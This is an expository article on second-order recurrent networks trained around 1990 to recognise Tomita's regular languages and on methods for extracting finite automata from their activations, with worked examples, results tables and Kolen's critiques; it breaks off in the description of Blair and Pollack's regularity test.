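# Second-order recurrent networks that learned regular grammars, and the automata extracted from them

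## The second-order network and how it was trained on strings

A second-order recurrent network is a small neural network that reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, computing each new state from products of the old state and the current symbol. Around 1990, several American groups trained such networks to tell the strings of a simple formal language from all other strings. Two of the groups, C. Lee Giles's (NEC Research Institute and the University of Maryland) and that of Raymond Watrous (Siemens Corporate Research) and Gary Kuhn (Center for Communications Research), then extracted a finite automaton from the trained network's activations. A finite automaton is a machine that can be drawn as a few circles and arrows. Their work is an early form of neural network interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally. Formal languages are convenient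 for that study because researchers who choose the language know in advance which machine a successful network should resemble.

### Regular languages and Tomita's seven

A language here is a set of strings. It is regular if some deterministic finite automaton (DFA, or "automaton" for short) recognises it. An automaton has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accepting states, and it has exactly one next state for every state and symbol. It reads a string from left to right, moving to the next state at each symbol, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state.

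The smallest automaton for the language of all strings of 0s and 1s that never contain 000 has four states. States A, B and C are accepting and represent input so far that ends in zero, one and two 0s, respectively. A 0 moves the automaton from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, and a 1 returns it to A from A, B or C. D is a non-accepting trap state that both symbols lead back to, so the automaton rejects any string that contains 000.

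Grammatical inference is the problem of recovering such a rule from a finite set of positive strings (inside the language) and negative strings (outside it). Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend the problem as a test for recurrent networks because the network must hold information for an indefinite time and has no features to extract from the input. Pollack (1991), in *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, points out that it is easy to find some automaton that fits the examples, since infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite sample. Finding the smallest such automaton is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

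The no-000 language is the fourth of seven that Tomita published in 1982, each with its own list of training strings. The others are strings of only 1s; repetitions of 10; strings with no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s; strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s; strings in which the counts of 1s and 0s differ by a multiple of three; and strings made of a block of 0s, a block of 1s, a block of 0s and a block of 1s, where any block may be empty. The lists are very short. For the fourth language, Tomita gave 11 positive strings, counting the empty one, and 9 negative. Even so, his program, a hill-climbing search over automata with only a few states, found the right machine for all seven languages.

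### One weight for each possible arc

In 1990 Giles, Sun and colleagues, in *Higher Order Recurrent Networks & Grammatical Inference*, applied a second-order network to this problem. Its update rule is

$$S_i(t+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, S_j(t)\, I_k(t)\Big)$$

Here $S_j(t)$ is the activation of state neuron $j$ after $t$ symbols, and the state vector lists all these activations. Each symbol of the alphabet has its own input neuron; $I_k(t)$ is 1 for the neuron that stands for the current symbol and 0 for the rest. The sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network is second-order because each weight multiplies a product of two activations, one from a state neuron and one from an input neuron.

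Suppose each state neuron stands for one state of an automaton, and exactly one of them is on. The weight $W_{ijk}$ then has an effect only when neuron $j$ is on and the current symbol is $k$. A large positive weight switches neuron $i$ on, and a large negative weight switches it off. The weight therefore encodes whether the automaton has an arc from state $j$ to state $i$ with the label $k$. A network with four state neurons and two symbols has 32 weights, one for each arc that a four-state automaton could have, and any one automaton uses eight of them.

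One can write the no-000 automaton directly into a network with four state neurons, A, B, C and D, and the start vector (1, 0, 0, 0). Each weight is $+H$ where the automaton has the corresponding arc and $-H$ everywhere else. The network accepts a string if neuron D finishes below 0.5. Whether the network behaves like the automaton depends on $H$.

With $H = 10$, the network works for strings of any length. After the string 0001, for example, the state vector is about (0.00005, 0.00005, 0.00005, 0.99995), and the network correctly rejects the string. If one neuron is above 0.9999 and the other three are below 0.0001, every weighted sum has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 9.99, so the sigmoid again gives values above 0.9999 or below 0.0001.

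With $H = 1$ the arcs are the same and the network fails on that very string:

| String read so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 00 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 000 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 0001 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

On the first 0, neuron B receives $+1$ and the others receive $-1$, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73 and 0.27. On the second 0, C receives B's 0.73 minus the three values of 0.27, which is about $-0.08$ and gives 0.48. On the third 0, D receives the old values of C and D minus those of A and B, for a sum of 0.42 and an activation of 0.60. The network still rejects at this point. When the 1 arrives, D receives its own 0.60 minus the combined 0.80 of A, B and C. The sum is $-0.20$, so D, which represents the trap state, drops to 0.45, and the network accepts a string that contains 000.

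Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed this leak for a similar construction, with a bias of $-H/2$ on each state neuron and most weights left at zero. In simplified form, each neuron repeatedly applies the map $x \mapsto \sigma(H(x - \tfrac12))$. The map's slope is at most $H/4$, so when $H$ is below 4, every starting value drifts to 0.5 and on and off become indistinguishable. When $H$ is above 4, the map has a high and a low stable value. Omlin and Giles then encoded a random 100-state automaton in a network and ran 1,000 random strings of length 1,000 through it. The errors disappeared once $H$ exceeded 6.3.

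Unlike this network, a trained one does not have to use one neuron per state. It can represent a state by any pattern of activations across its neurons, so extracting the automaton takes some work.

### What a first-order network cannot do in one step

The more common recurrent network of the time was first-order. It weights the state and the input separately and adds them:

$$S_i(t+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\, S_j(t) + \sum_k Y_{ik}\, I_k(t)\Big)$$

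A first-order network adds the contributions of the state and the symbol, so it cannot compute parity, the task of accepting strings with an odd number of 1s, when one of the state neurons serves as the output. Replacing a 0 by a 1 as the current symbol changes the output neuron's weighted sum by a fixed amount, $Y_{i1} - Y_{i0}$, whatever the state. After an even number of 1s, a further 1 must put the output above the threshold and a 0 must put it below, so this amount must be positive. After an odd number of 1s, the requirement is reversed and the amount must be negative. Adding state neurons does not help, because the argument holds however the network encodes its state. A second-order network avoids this contradiction because the effect of a symbol depends on the state.

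The course notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) credit the parity example to Goudreau, Giles and colleagues (1994), in *First-Order Versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks*. That paper shows that when neurons output only 0 or 1, a single-layer second-order network is strictly more powerful than a single-layer first-order one. It also shows that the first-order network becomes equally powerful if it has a separate output layer and may split states, that is, represent one state of the automaton by several equivalent ones. For parity, "odd" splits into "odd, and the last symbol was 1" and "odd, and the last symbol was 0". A neuron for the first of these only has to detect that the previous state was even and the current symbol is 1, which a weighted sum can do. The output layer then merges the two "odd" states.

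Goudreau and Giles (1993) noted in *On recurrent neural networks and representing finite-state recognizers* that an extra time step at the end of the string is also enough. Giles's group gave its networks such a step by adding a special end symbol. The theorem is therefore a weaker argument for second-order networks in practice than it first appears, and the practical evidence from the time is thin. Giles and colleagues reported in 1990 that a first-order network could also learn their test language, but much more slowly. Later, *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* described first-order networks with two recurrent layers that achieved results comparable to those of second-order networks. The second-order form still makes automata easy to write down and probably easier to learn.

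### Training

After the 1990 paper, Giles's group presented Giles, Chen and colleagues, in *Second-order recurrent neural networks for grammatical inference*, at a conference in 1991, with networks that usually converged after about a hundred passes through the training data. Pollack, at Ohio State University, published his study the same year. Then came two adjacent articles in the 1992 volume of *Neural Computation*: Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, and Watrous and Kuhn (1992), in *Induction of Finite-State Languages Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. Each has a companion from the 1991 meeting of NIPS, the main neural network conference: Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of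 Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. The Giles companion cites the group's journal article as already accepted. (It also describes the fourth Tomita language as barring more than three 0s in a row. That is a slip, since such a language needs five states and the paper gives four.)

All three groups trained their networks to classify strings. The training procedure compares one output neuron with the correct answer only after the network has read the whole string. This is harder than the prediction task common at the time, in which the network predicts the next symbol and gets an error signal at every step. With a single signal at the end, the procedure has to calculate how each weight affected the final output through every earlier state.

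Giles's group did this with real-time recurrent learning, which carries the necessary derivatives forward along with the string. For an output neuron $o$ and a target of 1 or 0, the error is $\tfrac12(\text{target} - S_o)^2$ at the last step. The derivative of each state neuron with respect to each weight obeys a recursion:

$$\frac{\partial S_i(t+1)}{\partial W_{lmn}} = \sigma' \Big[\delta_{il}\, S_m(t)\, I_n(t) + \sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, I_k(t)\, \frac{\partial S_j(t)}{\partial W_{lmn}}\Big]$$

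The first term is the direct effect of the weight at the current step, and the factor $\delta_{il}$ makes it zero unless the weight feeds neuron $i$. The second term is the weight's indirect effect through its influence on the earlier state. All derivatives start at zero. When the string ends, the procedure changes each weight by a learning rate times $(\text{target} - S_o)$ times the derivative of $S_o$. This uses the complete gradient but requires storing many derivatives. A network with four state neurons and three input neurons has 48 weights and must update 192 derivatives at every symbol.

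Watrous and Kuhn also computed the complete gradient, but by working backward from the end of the string. They used it in BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates the curvature of the error surface from successive gradients and so takes better steps than plain gradient descent. They also coded the input differently, with a single unit that took the value 0.1255 for the symbol 0 and 0.97255 for the symbol 1, so a weight in their network does not correspond to one arc as neatly as in Giles's.

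Pollack truncated the gradient, computing the error for the output neuron's weights only at the last step and for all other weights only one step earlier. If a string is bad because of a 000 near its beginning, this gradient contains no information about how the weights acted at that point.

The order of the training strings also mattered. In their NIPS experiments, Giles and colleagues began training on a small part of the data. Once the network had learned that part, or after 1,000 passes, they added ten strings that it still got wrong, and they repeated this for up to about 20 rounds. They presented short strings first, with equal numbers of positive and negative strings, and found that this was much faster than random order and converged more often. Omlin and Giles explain that training starts with short strings because gradient descent has trouble with long ones.

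### What the networks learned

Pollack trained his networks on Tomita's lists, with ten runs per language and up to 1,000 passes per run. All ten runs separated the positive and negative training strings for the first and fourth languages, and none did for the sixth. But none of the networks he examined had induced the ideal minimal automaton. Even the network for strings of only 1s would accept a string containing a 0 if enough 1s followed it. The networks generally had trouble learning trap states. Pollack observed that Tomita's program never had to learn one because Tomita had built it in.

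Watrous and Kuhn used the same lists and a network with three state units that was mathematically identical to Pollack's. They trained five networks per language from different random weights and tested each on all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols. An output above 0.9 counted as acceptance, one below 0.1 as rejection, and anything in between as undecided, so a score under 50% does not mean that the network did worse than random guessing.

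| Tomita language | Strings of up to 10 symbols in the language | Of these, in the training set | Perfect networks (of 5) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 652 | 11 | 0 | 78.31% |
| 4 | 1,103 | 10 | 0 | 60.92% |
| 5 | 683 | 9 | 0 | 66.83% |
| 6 | 683 | 10 | 0 | 46.21% |
| 7 | 561 | 11 | 0 | 55.74% |

A network that made no errors on strings up to length ten could still fail on longer ones. Of the two error-free networks for the first language, one also accepted a string of 100 ones. In the other, the state units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth symbol, and that network rejected the string.

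Watrous and Kuhn call the complete gradient a key element of their success. They may be right, but the comparison with Pollack does not isolate its effect, because they also changed the optimiser, trained to a far tighter tolerance and included the empty string. Even with the complete gradient, their networks did not learn languages 3 to 7 correctly. The network that scored 78.31% on language 3 had a mean squared error of only $8 \times 10^{-10}$ on its training strings and clearly accepted or rejected almost all the test strings. It had learned a definite rule that fitted the training strings but was not the rule for language 3.

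Two further experiments separate the effect of the data from that of the network's capacity. For language 4, Watrous and Kuhn kept the same network and five random starts but replaced Tomita's 20 strings with a random sample of about 10% of the 2,047 short strings. Accuracy rose from 21–61% to 92–100%, and one network made no errors, even on all strings up to length 15. For language 5, they kept Tomita's strings and increased the number of state units from 3 to 11, which raised the number of weights from 32 to 288. All five networks then fitted the training strings closely, which no smaller network had done, but they still did not learn the intended language, and the best scored only 63.36%.

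The results on language 5 can also be compared with those of Giles and colleagues, who had trained networks on this "dual parity" language in 1990. Their networks had three to five state neurons, about the same size as the networks that failed for Watrous and Kuhn. But they began with 30 short strings and then added every string of up to ten symbols that the network got wrong, about 30 more. After training on these roughly 60 strings, the network correctly classified every string up to length 20.

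Tomita's lists were sparse for this kind of learner in particular. His program succeeded with them because it could propose only machines with a few states. A network with continuous activations has no such limit, and as Watrous and Kuhn remark, it is not very surprising that it needs more examples. Omlin and Giles later measured how many more for a random ten-state automaton, training 25 networks with eight state neurons on each of several training sets. On average, the networks misclassified 38% of all strings up to length 15 after training on 100 strings, about 10% after 300, and 0.84% after 1,000. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks with the largest training set still misclassified 4.6%.

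## Reading a finite automaton out of a trained network

Almost every string leaves a trained network with a slightly different state vector, so extraction methods sort the vectors into finitely many groups, treat each group as a state, and record how the input symbols lead from group to group. Giles and his colleagues and Watrous and Kuhn both used this approach, but they divided the vectors differently.

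### Dynamic state partitioning

Giles and colleagues named their procedure dynamic state partitioning. It uses the trained network and its start vector, and it requires no knowledge of the language. For a network with $N$ state neurons it runs as follows:

1. Cut each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, into $q$ equal intervals, where $q$ is the quantization level. This divides the space of state vectors into $q^N$ cells.
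2. Find the cell that contains the start vector. This cell is the automaton's start state, and the start vector is its representative.
3. Feed each symbol of the alphabet to the network from that representative. For each symbol, record an arc from the current cell to the cell where the new vector lands.
4. If no earlier vector has reached that cell, keep the new vector as its representative and put the cell at the end of a queue. Otherwise discard the vector.
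5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next cell in the queue until the queue is empty.
6. Mark each cell as accepting or rejecting by the output neuron of its representative, and minimize the result.

The queue makes the search breadth-first, so it processes all one-symbol strings before any two-symbol string. This order determines which vector represents each cell, and Giles and colleagues note that a different order can produce a different automaton. Since each cell has a single representative, the extracted automaton always has exactly one next state for each state and symbol. Minimization then merges states from which exactly the same strings are accepted, which makes the automaton smaller without changing its language.

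The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so ten neurons with $q = 4$ give more than a million. The search visits few of them because it only reaches cells that the network can reach from its start vector, and training tends to gather the vectors into clusters. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth plotted the activations of second-order networks throughout training and saw such clusters form in every run. By the end of training, each symbol made the network jump from one cluster to another, much as an automaton changes state. Omlin and Giles illustrate the procedure with a two-neuron network, which has nine cells when $q = 3$ and gives six states before minimization.

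### The procedure applied to the four-neuron network

The hand-built network for the no-000 language, with weights of $+H$ and $-H$, is small enough to work through. With $q = 2$, each cell is defined by which neurons are at or above 0.5, so there are 16 cells.

With $H = 10$, extraction returns the intended automaton. The start vector lies in the cell where only A is on. Successive 0s lead to the cells where only B, then only C, then only D is on. A 1 leads from the A, B or C cell to the A cell, and both symbols lead from the D cell to itself. The search visits four cells and records eight arcs, and minimization merges no states.

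With $H = 1$ the search also visits four cells, but different ones. The table lists the activations in the order A, B, C, D.

| Neurons on | First vector in the cell | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.27, 0.73, 0.27, 0.27): B | (0.73, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27): A |
| B | (0.27, 0.73, 0.27, 0.27) | (0.18, 0.27, 0.48, 0.39): none | (0.73, 0.18, 0.18, 0.27): A |
| none | (0.18, 0.27, 0.48, 0.39) | (0.21, 0.28, 0.32, 0.60): D | (0.63, 0.21, 0.21, 0.37): A |
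| D | (0.21, 0.28, 0.32, 0.60) | (0.20, 0.27, 0.30, 0.61): D | (0.55, 0.20, 0.20, 0.45): A |

Only the last cell has D on, so that cell rejects and the other three accept. The extracted automaton differs from the intended one in a single arc, which leads from the trap state back to the start on a 1. It therefore accepts every string that does not end in 000. Extraction reveals the faulty arc because it involves running the network. Someone who read the weights one at a time would have missed the fault, because the weights have the same signs in both networks.

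The extracted automaton still does not match the network exactly. It correctly accepts 00100, which is in the no-000 language, but the network rejects it, with D at 0.51. After 001, the network's vector is (0.63, 0.21, 0.21, 0.37), which lies in the A cell. The representative of that cell is the start vector, from which a 0 leads to the B cell. From the actual vector, a 0 leads to (0.19, 0.46, 0.27, 0.43), where no neuron is on, and the next 0 pushes D over the threshold. The automaton also wrongly accepts 000100, which the network correctly rejects.

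### Cuts that follow the activations

Watrous and Kuhn's procedure checks for conflicts of this kind. They first record the state vectors the network produces on a set of strings. For each state unit, they make a histogram of its values and place a cut halfway between each pair of neighbouring peaks, so the boundaries depend on where the activations lie rather than on a fixed grid. They give each vector a state label according to the intervals its components fall into. They then trace the recorded strings through these labels to fill in a transition table.

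Watrous and Kuhn move or remove cuts to merge two states if the same state and symbol lead to both. They move or add cuts to split a state if a string the network accepts and one it rejects both end there. After each change they start over. If no set of cuts passes both checks, the network may have no finite-state interpretation. The cells of the $H = 1$ example would fail the first check on the strings 0 and 10. The network is in the A cell when the final 0 of each string arrives, but it ends in the B cell after 0 and in the cell where no neuron is on after 10.

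Watrous and Kuhn used a simpler approximation for most of their results. A vector joins an existing state if each of its components is within a threshold $\theta$ of that state's reference vector. Otherwise, it starts a new state. A higher $\theta$ merges states that a lower one would keep separate.

Five of their networks had classified every string of up to ten symbols correctly. All five yielded a correct automaton, and three yielded the minimal one. The other two automata had redundant states, a small defect because standard minimization would remove them. A bigger limitation is that the thresholds that worked ranged from 0.1 to 0.00001, so no single setting would have suited every network.

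The method also gave informative results for networks that had not fully learned their language. One network for the language of only 1s failed on runs of nine and ten 1s, and its automaton accepted runs only up to a length of about eight. Another network classified only 67% of the strings correctly, but its automaton was right except for one state wrongly marked as accepting. The network that made no errors on short strings but rejected a string of 100 ones produced an automaton that is correct for strings of any length, so the two must disagree on some long strings.

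### Recovering a grammar that the researchers did not know

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the language and could recognise the right automaton. For their NIPS paper, Giles and colleagues instead had a program generate a random automaton, which they did not look at. Its minimal form has ten states. The program labelled the first 1,000 strings in order, which include nearly all strings of up to nine symbols. They trained two networks with 6 state neurons and two with 10. Both of the larger networks and one of the smaller ones converged within 1,000 passes.

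They then had to choose a value of $q$ without knowing the answer. They extracted automata with several values of $q$ from networks with different numbers of neurons and different initial weights, and looked for a minimized automaton that recurred. Among the recurring ones they preferred the smallest, which they describe as an Occam's razor assumption. The automata had to be minimized before they could be compared, because the unminimized ones all seemed to differ, even when they had the same number of states.

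In this experiment, a ten-state automaton appeared at $q = 2$, 3 and 4 for the converged 6-neuron network and at $q = 2$ for one of the 10-neuron networks. The other minimized automata all differed from one another, and most had more than 100 states. Giles and colleagues chose the ten-state automaton before they retrieved the grammar from the program, and it matched the grammar exactly. The networks themselves had misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually fewer than 1%.

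The same paper tracks how the extracted automaton changes as a network trains on the fourth Tomita language. The automaton starts small, grows as the network learns, and then shrinks. Once the network has learned the language, the minimized automaton has four states for every $q$ tried. The result was less stable for the unknown grammar, where many values of $q$ produced huge automata.

A theorem by Casey helps explain the difference. Casey proved that if a network robustly models an automaton, dynamic state partitioning will find that automaton once the grid is fine enough. *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) cites this theorem in support of the method. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (2002; DTRNN stands for "discrete-time recurrent neural network") gives the main condition. Each automaton state needs its own separate region of state vectors, and each symbol must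 take every point of a region into the region of the correct next state. The four-neuron network with $H = 10$ meets this condition. The networks trained on the unknown grammar cannot have met it for the ten-state automaton, because they misclassified some strings, so the theorem does not explain why extraction succeeded on them. Those extractions used coarse grids, which smoothed over the networks' errors.

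### Why an automaton can be more accurate than its network

Omlin and Giles measured this effect on the networks they trained on a random ten-state automaton. They extracted automata from each network at different quantization levels and chose the smallest one that classified every training string correctly. The table gives average error rates.

| Training strings | Test strings | Networks | Extracted automata |
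|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all up to length 15 | 0.84% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | random, length 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 300 | random, length 1,000 | 25.89% | 12.39% |

With 1,000 training strings, the networks made more than five times as many errors on long strings as on short ones, while the automata stayed almost perfect. With 300, the automata made about half as many errors as the networks on long strings. With 100, the automata were no better than the networks on short strings. Ororbia, Xing and colleagues, including Giles, later trained second-order networks on the Tomita languages again and found that the extracted rules outperformed the networks in some cases.

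As a network reads a string, its state vector drifts from the point where it first represented a given state, and the network carries that displacement into the next step. The extracted automaton has the advantage because it keeps track of only the cell, not the vector's position within it. At every symbol, it in effect returns to that first point, so small displacements cannot build up.

Omlin and Giles analysed a simplified neuron that repeatedly applies $x \mapsto \sigma(H(x - \tfrac12))$. With $H = 3$ and a starting value of 1, it passes through 0.82, 0.72 and 0.66 and reaches 0.52 after ten steps. It never crosses 0.5, but by then a slight disturbance from another neuron could push it below. Extraction with $q = 2$ records a loop and stops after the first step, because 1 and 0.82 are both in the upper interval. The extracted automaton will therefore hold this state for ever, although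 the network's memory of it fades.

Zeng and colleagues saw drift in 14 of the 15 trained networks they examined, and accuracy on long strings dropped substantially. One network had learned the fourth Tomita language from 100 strings of up to 15 symbols. When they tested it on strings of up to 50 symbols, its well-separated clusters merged. They still extracted correct minimal automata from such networks using $k$-means clustering, which groups nearby vectors around a chosen number of centres. A generous number of centres, such as 20, gave the most reliable results.

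Zeng and colleagues then built the same correction into the network, with a threshold that resets each state neuron to 0.2 or 0.8 after every symbol. These networks needed about 30% more training passes, but their states remained stable however long the string was. The threshold had to be in place during training. When they added one to a network that had already been trained, its accuracy on its training strings fell from 100% to 85%, because the threshold did not match the positions of the clusters. A fixed extraction grid carries a similar risk, since its boundaries can cut through a cluster.

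Discarding drift only helps if the network's typical transitions are correct. A network trained on 100 strings has often learned a different rule, and an automaton that follows this rule without drift is still wrong. The discarded displacement can also contain useful information. In the $H = 1$ network, only the displacement still distinguishes 000100 from a string without 000, so the extracted automaton loses that distinction.

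The remaining difficulty is choosing among the automata. According to *State-space partition methods* (2002), the rule used with this kind of grid is to take the smallest $q$ whose automaton agrees with the training set. This is close to Omlin and Giles's preference for the smallest consistent automaton, because finer grids tend to produce more states. Both rules are sensible, since a grid that is too coarse merges states that the training strings show to be different, and so misclassifies some of those strings, while one that is too fine turns drift into extra states. However, users can't tell from the grid itself that it is too coarse. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) calls this an inherent weakness of methods that fix the partition in advance, since users have to run them several times and choose a result by a heuristic. Watrous and Kuhn's adjustable cuts avoid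 part of this problem, but they can be adjusted only for conflicts in the strings that the researchers happened to record.

Preferring small automata assumes that the true language has a small automaton. This assumption was safe in these experiments because the researchers had generated their data from automata with ten states or fewer. The rule also considers only the automata extracted from a given network, so a smaller consistent one may exist. Size also does not always distinguish the correct automaton from a faulty one. For example, if every negative string in a training set for the no-000 language ends in 000, the correct automaton and the faulty one from the $H = 1$ network both classify the whole set correctly, and both have four states.

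## Whether the extracted automaton describes the network

The four-neuron network with $H = 1$ rejects the string 000100, but the automaton extracted from it with $q = 2$ accepts it. After 0001, the network's state vector lies in the same cell as the start vector, because A is the only neuron at or above 0.5 in both. The automaton is therefore back in its start state, but the network processes the remaining 00 from a vector that differs from the start vector. The table lists the activations of A, B, C and D and shows which neurons are on.

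| | From the start vector | From the vector after 0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the next 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0): A | (0.55, 0.20, 0.20, 0.45): A |
| After one 0 | (0.27, 0.73, 0.27, 0.27): B | (0.20, 0.43, 0.27, 0.48): none |
| After two 0s | (0.18, 0.27, 0.48, 0.39): none | (0.20, 0.27, 0.37, 0.53): D |

A somewhat finer grid does not help. With $q = 3$ the vector after 0001 shares a cell with the vector after 001, and with $q = 4$ it shares one with the vector after 01. Both resulting automata still accept 000100.

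### Recovering the grammar or describing the network

Whether this disagreement matters depends on the purpose of the automaton. Omlin and Giles look for the automaton that labels as many strings as possible the same way as the unknown source grammar. For that purpose, it is good if extraction removes the network's errors. Someone who wants to know what the network computes needs a faithful automaton, one that reproduces the network's behavior, including its errors.

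The two aims conflict whenever the network is imperfect. A string has only two possible labels, so an automaton and its network disagree on exactly the strings that only one of them labels correctly. Omlin and Giles did not measure this disagreement, but their error rates set limits on it. On strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks with the largest training set disagreed with their automata about 4.6% of the time. Networks trained on 300 strings disagreed at least 13.5% of the time, and possibly as much as 38%.

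Vahed and Omlin (2004), in *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, conceded that limits on the number of clusters can make an automaton unfaithful to the network, perhaps even on the training set. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) separately reports how often extraction recovers the target machine and how well the extracted machine predicts the model's own outputs.

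A finite automaton that describes the network exactly may not exist. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) points out that training a network on a regular language does not guarantee that the language the network recognizes is regular.

### Kolen's objections

John Kolen of Ohio State University was an early critic of extraction. His paper *Fool's Gold* starts from the definition of a state in automata theory, under which two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Extraction methods instead group state vectors by closeness, which is a good substitute only if vectors that start close together go on to behave alike.

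In some systems, nearby states do not stay close together. One of Kolen's examples is the map $x \mapsto 2x \bmod 1$, which doubles a number and drops the whole part. Under this map, the points 0.100 and 0.101 are 0.512 apart after nine steps. Suppose the output is A below 0.5 and B otherwise. Starting from 0.1, the system passes through 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so its outputs begin AAABB. Dynamic state partitioning with $q = 2$ would find that 0.1 leads to 0.2, which is in the same interval, and would stop there. The extracted machine would have one state and always output A. A finer grid has the same problem. The map stretches each interval of width $w$ to width $2w$, too wide to fit inside one interval, so every interval has more than one possible successor. The extracted machine looks deterministic only because the procedure follows a single representative point from each interval.

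Kolen shows that a recurrent network can also behave this way. He took a network with three state units and started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, all the points still gave the same output. After 17 steps, they lay on both sides of the output boundary, and after 50 they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves.

This shows what recurrent networks can do, but it is weak evidence about trained ones, because Kolen's network receives no input and he set its weights directly instead of training it on a language. An extracted automaton can also be unfaithful when the network is not chaotic. In the $H = 1$ network, a 0 always shrinks the distance between two vectors to 71% or less of its previous value, and a 1 shrinks it to 87% or less. The two vectors in the table above start 0.69 apart, and the distance falls to 0.37 after one 0 and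 0.18 after two. Extraction still gives the wrong answer for 000100, because the vectors end up on opposite sides of the output boundary as they approach each other.

Kolen's other argument is that the class of language a system appears to produce depends on how the researcher divides its states into cells. The example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. At regular intervals an observer writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left. A wheel that turns once every ten intervals repeats rrrrrlllll, and at any fixed speed the lengths of the runs differ by at most one. The language pooled from wheels of many speeds contains $r^n l^n$, $r^n l^{n+1}$ and $r^{n+1} l^n$ for every $n$. No finite automaton recognises it, since the automaton would have to count the r's without limit. The language is context-free, one class above regular. If the observer divides the wheel into three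 regions, the language has three matching counts and is context-sensitive, a higher class still. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias, not the system, determines whether a dynamical system is equivalent to a finite automaton.

That conclusion is too strong for a network trained to accept or reject strings. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run with two regions and at most seven with three regions, so the unlimited counts come from pooling the wheels. The observer also has less freedom with a trained network than with a wheel, because the network's output neuron and threshold fix which strings it accepts. Redrawing the cells can make the automaton more or less faithful, but it cannot change the language the network accepts.

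Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, also challenged the main empirical support for extraction, the clusters of state vectors in trained networks. He ran untrained networks with two state units and random weights on strings of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a small automaton that psychologists had used to study implicit learning. The vectors still clustered, in both first-order and second-order networks, because of the shrinking just described. When every symbol pulls the vectors closer together, strings that end in the same few symbols produce nearby vectors.

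Clusters alone therefore do not prove that a network has learned an automaton. But Kolen's choice of grammar makes the result look more general than it is, because in the Reber grammar the last two symbols determine the state. In the no-000 language, a 000 matters however long ago it occurred, and in the language with even counts of 0s and 1s, every symbol matters. A network that only shrinks distances must eventually lose this information, so the random clusters cannot explain success on these languages.

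Kolen grants that none of this matters much to an engineer who trains a network to obtain an automaton and then throws the network away. He compares training to interior methods in linear programming, which reach a corner of a region by moving through the middle instead of along the edges. On this view, Giles and colleagues still succeeded with the unknown ten-state grammar. But Kolen disputes the further claim that the automaton explains the network.

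### Networks with an endless supply of states

A system whose state is a single number can recognise a language that no finite automaton can. Pollack gives an example that recognises balanced parentheses. The state starts at 1, an opening parenthesis halves it, and a closing one doubles it, so the state is $2^{-n}$ when $n$ parentheses are open, and there is no limit to $n$. Closing a parenthesis when none is open sends the state from 1 to 0, where it stays. The system accepts if the state ends above 0.75.

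Dynamic state partitioning extracts an automaton from this system with no sign of a problem. With $q = 10$ the automaton has five states, one for each depth from zero to three and a trap state. It is correct up to depth three, but the fourth opening parenthesis takes the system's state to 0.0625, which lies in the same interval as 0, so the automaton treats it as an error. With $q = 100$ the automaton has eight states and is correct up to depth six.

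Pollack found signs of something similar in his trained networks. He had expected one clump of vectors for each state of an automaton, and the networks for languages 1 and 4 looked like that. For languages 3, 6 and 7, the plots showed intricate scattered sets instead. He divided the space of state vectors into small cubes and counted the cubes that the network could reach, treating each one as a state. For language 7, the number kept growing as the cubes got smaller. He estimated the set's correlation dimension, a measure of how densely its points fill space, as 1.4. At that dimension, cubes a tenth as wide give roughly 25 times as many states. A finite set of points has dimension 0 and a smooth curve has dimension 1, so Pollack took the value as good evidence of a fractal.

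A network with infinitely many state vectors can still recognize a regular language. Under the definition Kolen himself uses, vectors count as one state if the network classifies every continuation the same way from each of them, however far apart they are. Pollack's count measures the geometry of the set of vectors, not how many of them behave differently.

His study of parity shows more directly how the correct description of a network can change during training. He trained a network with two state units on strings of up to five symbols, saved the weights after each pass, and tested every saved version on long runs of 1s, which should make the output alternate forever. From pass 60 to pass 80, the network got better at separating short strings, but its output on long runs still settled to a single value. At pass 85, a small change in the weights made the alternation permanent. Before that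 pass, the network could not have computed parity on strings of arbitrary length.

### Testing whether a network is regular

Blair and Pollack devised a test based on behaviour instead of closeness. It works as follows:

1. Divide the reachable state vectors into an accepting and a rejecting group.
2. Split a group if the same symbol takes some of its vectors to one group and some to another.
3. Repeat step 2 until no group needs splitting.

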